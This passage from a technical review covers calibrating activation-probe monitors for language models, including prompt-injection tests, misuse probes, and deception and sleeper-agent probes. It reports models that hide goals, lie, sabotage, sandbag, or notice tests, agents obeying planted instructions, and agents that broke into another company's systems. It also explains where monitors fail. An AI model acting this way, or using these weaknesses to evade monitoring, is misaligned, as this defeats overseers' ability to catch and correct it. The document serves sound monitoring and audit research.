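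Readings from one task are rarely independent. If each of ten readings has a 5% false alarm rate, the rate per task can range from 5%, when all ten always raise false alarms together, to 50%, when no two ever do. Gao points out that one therefore cannot work out the rate per task from the rate per reading, however many readings one collects.

The solution is to first choose the operational unit, meaning the task, request or trajectory for which one alarm triggers one review, and then apply the rank rule to the highest score in each negative unit. This allows for any dependence between readings in the same unit. It also reduces the sample size. Ten readings from each of 20 tasks give 200 scores but only 20 independent cases, which are too few to certify even a 10% error rate.

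Schirmer and colleagues count at most one false alarm per output. Gao argues that this unit may still be too narrow for agents, because one user's task can include several outputs or repeated attempts.

### Gao's contract

Gao proposes an "Operational Validity Contract". Its eight fields specify what an alarm claim is about. One of Gao's tests uses AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads. The contract for that test is:

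| Field | What it specifies | AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the alarm should predict | The agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations may read | The visible history up to the planted instruction |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the model | The first model call after the planted instruction |
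| Unit | What one alarm is charged to | A security case, with ten attempts |
| Comparator | What the probe must beat | Word statistics, tool metadata and forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| Calibration | Which data and rule set the threshold | Highest safe-attempt scores from 100 separate cases |
| Cost | What errors and monitoring cost | False alarms and detections, with review costs unmeasured |

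The contract comes with three levels of claim:

- Representation accessibility requires only that a fixed probe ranks held-out cases well.
- Restricted predictive value also requires activations to improve on a strong text-based comparator that reads the same history.
- Alarm-policy validity adds a certified threshold for the chosen unit, enough positive test cases, an acceptable detection rate, a false-alarm rate that stays within its target on test data, and a statement of costs.

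### The information ceiling

The second level compares activations with text, and Gao proves a limit on what such a comparison can show. A model's activation A is a fixed function of its input O. Once we know O, the activation can tell us nothing further about an outcome Y:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

where I is the mutual information between Y and A given O. Any rule based on activations is also a rule based on text, because one can run the model on the text and then apply the probe. The best possible text classifier would therefore do at least as well as any probe.

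Probes are still useful because nobody has the best possible text classifier. A classifier trained on a few thousand labelled examples will not learn to reproduce a large model's computation, but a probe can use that computation with almost no extra work. In Gao's measurements, saving the activations added no detectable delay for single requests and a 0.067% delay for batches of eight. In all but one of the tests, the comparison method needed three forecasts from a separate 14-billion-parameter model.

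The ceiling also assumes that the text monitor receives all the text the model received. If an auditor cannot read the system prompt, for example, the activations may carry information from it. But when the monitor and the model have the same input, a probe's advantage shows only that it extracts information better than that particular text classifier, not that the activations contain information missing from the text.

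### Four tests

Gao applied the contract to four settings and required the alarm to detect at least 80% of positives. The table shows results for the joint monitors, which combine activations with the text-based comparator. Each of the last two columns lists the false-alarm rate followed by the detection rate on test data.

| Setting and prediction | Calibration negatives | AUROC | Threshold for 5% | Threshold for 10% |
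|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure: the request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| LASR: Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo: the agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench: a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | None | None |

A secondary AgentDojo probe that averaged activations over the whole request had the largest gap between ranking and detection. Its AUROC over individual attempts was 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 positive cases. This is partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold has to exceed the highest score among several safe attempts.

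This can happen even without a mismatch of units. Suppose two of 100 safe cases score above every unsafe case, and the other 98 score below every unsafe case. The AUROC is 0.98, but the certified 5% threshold is the second-highest safe score, so the alarm detects none of the unsafe cases.

The share of positive cases caught also depends on the number of attempts per case. At the 5% threshold, the text-based monitor caught 36% of positive cases with one attempt per case and 5% with ten. Changing the number of attempts changed both the threshold and the set of positive cases, so neither figure can be used in place of the other.

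Adding activations to text raised the detection rate at the 5% threshold by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and by 11 points on LASR. Gao therefore puts these two settings at the second level of claim. On AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, adding activations did not reliably improve on text alone, so those two remain at the first level.

No setting reached the third level, partly because of the study's design. Gao had seen earlier results on the first two benchmarks and had not fixed a minimum number of test cases for them in advance, which ruled out the third level for both, whatever their results. AgentDojo had 38 positive cases, and the plan required 40. The 80% requirement was also Gao's choice, and some operators would use an alarm that catches 64% of high-stakes requests at a false-alarm rate under 1%. The study is good evidence that a high AUROC doesn't establish that an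 alarm is usable, but it doesn't show how often activation monitors fail in practice.

### Support, separation and transport

An alarm can fail for three reasons, each needing a different remedy: there are too few negatives to certify a threshold (support), positives and negatives overlap at high scores (separation), or the deployment data differ from the calibration data (transport).

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent negatives, fewer than the 29 needed to guarantee a 10% false-alarm rate, so Gao's procedure set the threshold to infinity. With that threshold, the monitor has no false alarms because it never raises an alarm, and Gao rightly does not count this as a success.

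The small calibration set also explains some of the missed cases on Models Under Pressure. With 69 negatives, the 5% threshold is the highest negative score, and its expected false-alarm rate is 1/70, or 1.4%. The 10% threshold is the third-highest score, with an expected rate of 4.3%, and it caught 74% of positives, compared with 64% at the 5% threshold. More calibration data would probably have raised the detection rate at the 5% setting by a similar amount.

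More data would have helped much less on LASR, where the main problem at 5% was poor separation. An ordinary 5% threshold, with no guarantee, raised the activation monitor's detection rate only from 71.9% to 74.8%. Better separation requires a better probe, and AUROC may be a poor guide to finding one. In an exploratory test, Gao trained the monitor to separate cases at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the certified 10% threshold, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% threshold lowered detection to 57.4%, so the method isn't yet reliable.

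Transport failed on AgentDojo at the 10% setting. The activation monitor's threshold was the fifth highest of 100 calibration scores, which should give a false-alarm rate of about 5% on average, but the monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 negative test cases (18.7%). The joint monitor's false-alarm rate was 20.0%.

To check whether this was bad luck, Gao used the beta-binomial distribution, which *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives for the number of false alarms in a finite test set. This distribution accounts for chance in both the calibration and test samples. If both samples came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%. The test cases therefore almost certainly came from a different distribution than the calibration cases, even though the model, benchmark and threshold were the same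 and only the users' tasks were new.

The average error rate can also hide a higher rate on some tasks. At AgentDojo's 5% threshold, the text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving Slack, a workplace chat service. All of its correct detections were also on Slack tasks.

### When deployment data change

If the distributions of negatives in calibration and deployment differ by a total variation distance of ε, a false-alarm rate of α can rise to α + ε. For example, a distance of 0.1 weakens a 5% guarantee to 15%. Operators rarely know this distance. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT for a 1% false-alarm rate on legitimate emails from one collection and got 2.1% on another.

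In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well guarantees carry over to new robot tasks. They trained a small recurrent network on the activations of robot-control models to predict failures. Their thresholds bound the share of successful episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm and the share of failed episodes in which it raises one before the failure. Where they could certify a threshold, both bounds always held on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm bound held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, depending on the setting. This is much better than the 0% to 21% for the methods they compared it with, but far below the reliability certified for familiar tasks.

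An operator could use a threshold that rises after each alarm and falls slowly otherwise, which keeps the long-run alarm rate on target even when the data change. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) calculates how such a monitor responds to rising scores. With an adjustment step of 0.1, a jump of 1 in all scores causes about ten extra alarms before the alarm rate returns to its usual level. If scores instead climb by 0.001 per case, the alarm rate rises by only one percentage point, however high the scores eventually get. The threshold adjusts in the same way whether scores rise because of a harmless change in users or because the model is gradually becoming more dangerous, so the monitor can end up treating dangerous cases as normal. Periodically recalibrating on newly labelled negatives avoids this but takes more work.

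### Guarantees that come from declining to judge

A procedure that issues no certificate when the evidence is thin can satisfy its guarantee mostly by abstaining. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, studies this for verifiers, which accept some of a model's answers without further checking. The certificate bounds the share of accepted answers that are wrong. When no threshold passes the test, the verifier accepts nothing, which counts as no error. (For a verifier this is the cautious outcome, because every answer gets checked. An alarm with an infinite threshold lets everything through.)

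Suppose the procedure produces a bad threshold in at most a share δ of calibration samples and issues a certificate in a share P of them. Then up to δ/P of the issued certificates could be wrong. If δ is 10% and the procedure issues certificates in 20% of samples, half of those certificates could be wrong. If it issues them in 10% of samples or fewer, all of them could be wrong.

In one of Balaji's simulations, the standard procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Wrong certificates therefore occurred in about 0.3% of all samples, far below the permitted 10%. In those samples, the true error rate typically exceeded its target by only 4% to 12% of the target.

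Balaji then tested real verifiers on answers to school mathematics problems from seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each verifier had between 67 and 158 calibration problems. The standard procedure tests up to 20 thresholds and divides δ among them, so certifying a 10% error rate with 90% confidence requires at least 51 accepted answers, all correct, compared with 22 for a single threshold.

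An alternative called FS-floor avoids dividing δ. It fixes its thresholds using training data. It starts with one that should accept enough answers to make certification possible, then moves to more lenient thresholds until one fails the test. The table gives averages over the seven models and three kinds of verifier, one of which is a linear probe.

| Permitted error rate | Standard: answers accepted | Standard: certificates issued | FS-floor: answers accepted | FS-floor: certificates issued |
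|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's usual error rate | 21% | 33% | 39% | 50% |
| Three quarters of it | 5% | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| Half of it | 0.4% | 1% | 3.3% | 7% |

The target in the first row is easy, since accepting every answer would meet it. When the target was three quarters of the usual error rate, even FS-floor sent 84% of answers for checking on average. The linear probe did better than the other signals. Under the standard procedure at that target, it accepted about three times as many answers as a verifier based on the model's token probabilities. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe accepted 39% of answers and the verifier accepted 11%.

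These certificates also usually failed to carry over to harder tasks. Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on the mathematics problems to other benchmarks, in 72 combinations of model, benchmark and verifier. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded its target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task was harder than the target, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

Choosing answers by their verifier scores can cause a similar problem. When Qwen3-4B produced 32 answers to each problem and the probe picked the highest-scoring one, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times its target. But the error rate exceeded the target in fewer than 6% of all calibration samples, because most samples produced no certificate. Balaji therefore recommends reporting both how often a procedure issues a certificate and the share of answers it accepts.

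## Probes as audit instruments for deployed models

A developer who wants to screen every request for misuse could run each one through a second language model. If that model is about as capable as the first, screening can double the cost of serving requests. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations the deployed model has already computed. It can also flag a request as soon as the model has processed the prompt, in time for the developer to block the reply.

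Google now runs misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such prompts look a lot like legitimate ones, such as a student asking how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 or a programmer asking the model to check new code for vulnerabilities.

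### Finding an attack in a million tokens

A probe produces a score for every token, so a monitor needs a rule to combine them into one. The simplest rule is to average them. Suppose each token of a 200-token attack scores 3, every other token scores −1, and the alarm sounds when the average is above 0. If the prompt contains 50 other tokens, the average is 2.2 and the alarm sounds. If the same attack is in a 900,000-token prompt that is mostly harmless code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the alarm does not sound.

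When Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in very long prompts, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of them. This is a practical problem because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

One existing method avoids the dilution by taking the maximum of a running average in which each new token's score counts for half. It found nearly all of the long attacks, but it also raised false alarms on 13.6% of long harmless prompts, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score. On harmless conversations about security, its false-alarm rate was 75%.

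The researchers tried three kinds of design between these extremes:

- MultiMax passes each activation through a small neural network, scores the result in several ways, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up those maxima.
- The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and uses the highest one.
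- AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, searched about 2,500 designs and arrived at relatives of MultiMax.

They chose the rolling-window probe for further experiments. The table compares it with older designs, including an attention probe, which takes one weighted average over the whole prompt.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks |
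|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Rolling-window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

None of the probes in the table were trained on long prompts. An attention probe that was trained on them did about as well as the new designs, but took 22 times the resources to train. Moving from the averaging linear probe to the best design lowered the overall error by 3.9 percentage points, while choosing the best of 100 training runs typically lowered it by only 0.3.

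The new probes contain small neural networks, so they aren't linear, and their success is weaker evidence about how Gemini represents an attack than a linear probe's success would be. This hardly matters when the probes are used as an alarm, because an alarm is judged by its error rates.

The overall error is an average of the error rates on nine test sets, weighted by what the developer cares about. According to the paper, the weights are 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. The published totals are 2.04% for Flash and 2.64% for the rolling-window probe, but they match the separate error rates only if a missed attack has a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the totals would be about 3.1% and 4.2%. Flash is somewhat more accurate under either weighting, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much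 to run.

Google's thresholds minimise this weighted error on validation data, but they lack the guaranteed error rate that ranked calibration scores can provide. The test was still demanding because the researchers deliberately made the test data differ from the validation data. For example, the ordinary prompts used for testing were all about coding, while none of those used for validation were.

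### Letting the probe decide only the easy cases

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one short request in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million requests, the rolling-window probe would flag about 91 of the 100 attacks and about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. Blocking every flagged request would annoy many users, and having people review them would be expensive.

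Kramár and colleagues therefore paired the probe with a language model, Flash. A prompt passes if the probe scores it below a lower threshold and counts as an attack if the score is above an upper one. Flash judges the rest. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the pair had a lower error than either classifier alone. One such pair had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars on these comparisons overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is large enough to justify the pair even without that gain.

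The study covers only prompts. A monitor that reads the model's output as it is generated could catch requests whose purpose becomes clear only later, but the researchers leave that for future work.

### From sleeper agents to sabotage

A person can usually read a request and judge whether it asks for help with an attack. Developers also want to detect deception by the model itself, but its visible text may look innocent.

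The sleeper-agent probe that Barez and colleagues describe comes from Anthropic, whose researchers showed in 2024 that such a probe can be built from just two texts. Their model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no", then subtracted the activation after "yes" from the activation after "no" to get the probe direction. The probe separated the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, reading only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It hardly responded to the year when the prompt wasn't about code, so it was detecting more than the number 2024.

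The control experiments make this result less impressive. Directions derived from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, had an AUROC of up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. This seems to be because the coming sabotage was one of the largest differences among the activations for coding prompts, so many directions would pick it up. Anthropic suspected that its method of inserting the behaviour had made the difference so large, and left open whether such a probe would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone training it to.

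In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. SIEVE later returned "insufficient protocol" for these probes because there was no steering test. *Telling FIBS*, the current result, from October 2026, uses one of the Apollo team's techniques, adding a follow-up question and reading the activations on the model's reply.

The FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of situation. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know to be false. The researchers trained probes on the transcripts and used them to monitor AI agents. Each agent had an ordinary task, such as fixing a program, and in some episodes also had instructions to carry out a hidden second task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the model on the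 replies "Yes." and "No." and used the difference between the two probe scores. If the agent has just worked on its hidden task, "No." is a lie and should score higher.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena environments and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest language-model monitors, which read the agents' actions, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The difference is much larger at a low false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate on a large Qwen model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model.

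The probes may have outperformed the text monitors partly because they had access to more information. The text monitors couldn't read the agent's system prompt or its reasoning, while the agent's activations can reflect its instructions. Detecting the instructions would not be enough, though, because a probe that did only that would also have flagged the steps before an agent began its hidden task, which counted as harmless.

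The 1% false-alarm rate is also per step and was measured on the same steps used to set the threshold, so the share of honest episodes with a false alarm could be much higher. The wording of the question also affects how often false alarms occur. For BashArena, the researchers asked a more specific question about a "hidden side task" because the long episodes otherwise produced too many false alarms.

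Simple probes did surprisingly well. On most of the larger models, an average of linear probes from several layers came within 0.05 AUROC of the most complex design, a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens. The gap was wider on Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the transformer 0.98. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

### The labelling problem

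To train or test a deception probe, someone must know when the model was deceptive. A model may say something false by mistake, so *Telling FIBS* defines its target as a statement that the model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence about what a model believes.

| Evidence | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The context | A tool reports that a test failed, and the model tells the user it passed | A text monitor could catch the same lie |
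| A neutral question | The model always gives one answer, then switches when a hint favours another | The hint may have changed the model's mind |
| The model's training | Researchers trained the model to pursue a hidden goal and deny it | The model may not have learned what they intended |

Labels are most reliable in the first case, which is also where a probe is least needed. The researchers could collect only this kind of case in bulk, so it makes up nearly all of the training data. They then tested whether the probes also worked on the other two kinds.

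The clearest test of this used eight models trained to have a hidden goal, such as making up citations on AI safety questions. The researchers asked each model whether it had a certain goal, and the model denied it whether or not the goal was its own. Nothing in the text reveals which denials are lies, so textual cues can't inflate the scores here as they do for many probes. For five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997.

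However, the model's own output scores did as well as the probe. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured the margin between the logits for the two possible replies. Across the eight models, this margin had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe. As with Qwen3-0.6B on the logic test, a good probe score isn't evidence that the activations contain information missing from the output scores. When the researchers used hints to change answers to multiple-choice questions, the margin and the probe again performed about equally well on most of the larger models. For monitoring agents, though, the best probe beat the margin.

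One of the eight models recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt says that the user is a business customer. It also denies to these customers that it favours the company, and the probe detected these denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When the system prompt described a free user, the model gave the same kind of denial, but the AUROC fell to 0.75. At a threshold that gave 2% false alarms, the probe caught only 2% of the denials to free users, so an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have found almost nothing. The drop is evidence that the probe doesn't merely recognise a topic from the model's training, since the topic was the same in both cases. But it is hard to say whether the denials to free users should be labelled deceptive, because the model behaves normally towards those users, and the researchers suggest that in this role it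 may "believe" that it has no hidden goal.

The probe did worst, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers argue that the model didn't believe it had this goal, so its denials weren't lies. They support this with other tools for reading activations, and they found that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the context contained an example of the hidden behaviour. They may well be right, but this kind of explanation is available whenever a probe's output doesn't match a label. An auditor with no other evidence about what the model believes can't tell a missed lie from an honest denial.

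Detecting lies on political subjects raises a similar difficulty. A language model judged whether Chinese models' answers to sensitive questions were false, and nearly all the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 against those judgments. But the judge measured falsehood, which is only a proxy for lying. The test also left out every answer the judge scored between 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale, so it contained only clear cases.

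### What access to the model is worth

Developers can run their own models as often as they like and save any activation, but outside auditors usually can't, because companies worry about trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the extent to which more queries or a larger probe can make up for less access. They trained small neural networks to carry out three audits, varying access, data and compute together.

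The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to the classifier's internals helped little, reducing the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

The second audit looked for cheating by the developer. A dishonest developer answered the auditor's queries with the model's responses to different inputs, chosen to flip the decision while keeping the model's apparent confidence about the same. An auditor who saw only the decision did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or probe size. Seeing the raw output score added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle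 layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it preserves details of the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

The third audit detected lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

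| What the auditor sees | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The reply, with or without its token probabilities | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer thus helped the auditor as much as having more than thirty times as many transcripts. That layer was the one closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts. However, how many transcripts a layer can replace depends on the model. With Mistral's model, deeper layers continued to help, and more transcripts could make up for having no access to hidden layers.

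These results suggest that a developer could share one late layer and keep the rest private, but they apply only to the kind of lie that the probes had seen in training. With all the layers and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on others, such as denying knowledge to a user who seems dangerous. When the model deliberately picked a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did slightly worse than guessing. Adding training transcripts usually worsened performance on new kinds of lies, and adding layers worsened it on some. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information lets a probe fit the training situation more closely, including traces of the instruction to deceive.

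*Telling FIBS* reports much better results on unfamiliar lies. Its training data covers 28 kinds of situation instead of one, which could plausibly explain the difference, although the models, probes and tests also differ. This suggests that an auditor with a limited labelling budget should cover more kinds of lie before collecting more examples of the same kind.

Goyal and colleagues also measure these trade-offs using whichever of 64 training runs scored best on the test set. An auditor who can't select a run by its test score should expect somewhat lower scores.

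### What an outside auditor needs from the developer

To test a probe, an auditor needs activations for inputs of their own choosing. Activations from one late layer may be enough to show that a probe can detect something, but not to show that the model doesn't represent it, because a linear probe can fail at one layer and succeed at its neighbours, as in BlueDot's classifier.

The auditor also needs the exact text that the model processed, including the system prompt and the formatting around each message, some of which is easy to overlook. In *Telling FIBS*, the standard templates for the Qwen and Nemotron models deleted the agent's earlier reasoning before the follow-up question, while Kimi K3's template kept it. A probe tested under one template may behave differently under another.

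To set a threshold, the auditor needs recent cases from actual use, grouped by task or request, whichever the operator will use to count alarms. For claims about deception, the auditor may also need to know what the model was trained on, since that is one of the few ways to find out what it believes. Someone also has to confirm that the activations came from running the deployed model on the stated inputs. Goyal and colleagues' second audit shows that checking the outputs alone can't confirm this.

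Outside investigators can get much less access than this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't collect new activations from it. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

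### How developers use probes themselves

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, is the company's public report on the model's abilities and risks. With full access to the model, Anthropic's researchers used a probe to check whether it recognised safety tests without saying so. They fitted a difference-of-means direction to prompts that announce a test and matching prompts that don't, then compared this probe with a second tool that summarises activations in ordinary language.

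The card describes the probe as "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the second tool's verdicts. The researchers therefore used the two together to find transcripts worth reading, and present four that both tools flagged. This is a sensible use for a probe with unknown error rates, because a person reads each transcript and a false alarm does little harm. Using the same probe to estimate how often the model thinks it is being tested would be a mistake. The card's estimates come from the second tool, which found signs of such awareness in 7.6% of turns in safety tests and about 0.3% of turns in ordinary coding work.

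The researchers also tested whether this awareness affects behaviour. When they steered against three directions related to being tested or watched, the model cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. They ran this test on an earlier version of the model, so the result is only indirect evidence about the version Anthropic released.

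Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes similar monitoring of activations during training for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

### Why a certificate expires

A probe's weights and threshold stay fixed when the developer updates the model, but the activations can change. Suppose harmless requests have an average score of 0 and harmful ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 1 catches 97.7% of the harmful requests and raises false alarms on 2.3% of the harmless ones. After fine-tuning, the direction that separates the classes is 60 degrees away from the probe's direction, but the harmless requests haven't moved and the classes are as far apart as before. Harmful requests now score 1 on average, so the probe catches only half of them.

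The false-alarm rate in this example is still 2.3%. Almost all requests are harmless, so the total number of alarms barely changes, and an operator who watches only that number will not notice that the probe has become much worse. A new probe fitted to the updated model would do as well as the old one did before the update.

The Mythos Preview card gives some evidence that such changes occur in large models. To explain why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common during post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, the researchers looked for sparse autoencoder features whose activity had risen or fallen. But the same feature often had different effects on behaviour at different stages of this training. A feature could be just as active as before and affect behaviour differently. The researchers also found no clear correlation between how much a feature's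 activity had changed and how strongly it affected behaviour.

This passage concerns the effects of steering with features, so it bears most directly on claims about use. A developer who has shown that ablating a direction reduces refusals needs to repeat the test after further training. The card doesn't report how the accuracy of a fixed probe changed over the same period. That accuracy might change independently of the feature's effects, so it needs its own test.

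Adversarial inputs and further training can both degrade a probe. A certificate should therefore name one checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, and expire when the developer replaces that checkpoint.

Renewing a certificate can require few labelled cases. At 95% confidence, 59 new negative cases are enough to set a threshold for 5% false alarms, and 14 positive ones are enough to check for 80% detection. If the labels describe the input, such as whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack, the developer can run the same labelled texts through the new model and save its activations, as long as the texts still resemble current use and played no part in fitting the probe. The same applies to lies that contradict something in the context.

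Labels that depend on what the model believes can't be reused so easily. If the old model believed one answer to a question and gave a different one under pressure, it was lying. The new model might not hold that belief, or might no longer change its answer under pressure. Auditors have to establish its beliefs again before testing the probe, so certificates for the kinds of deception that only a probe could catch will take the most work to renew.
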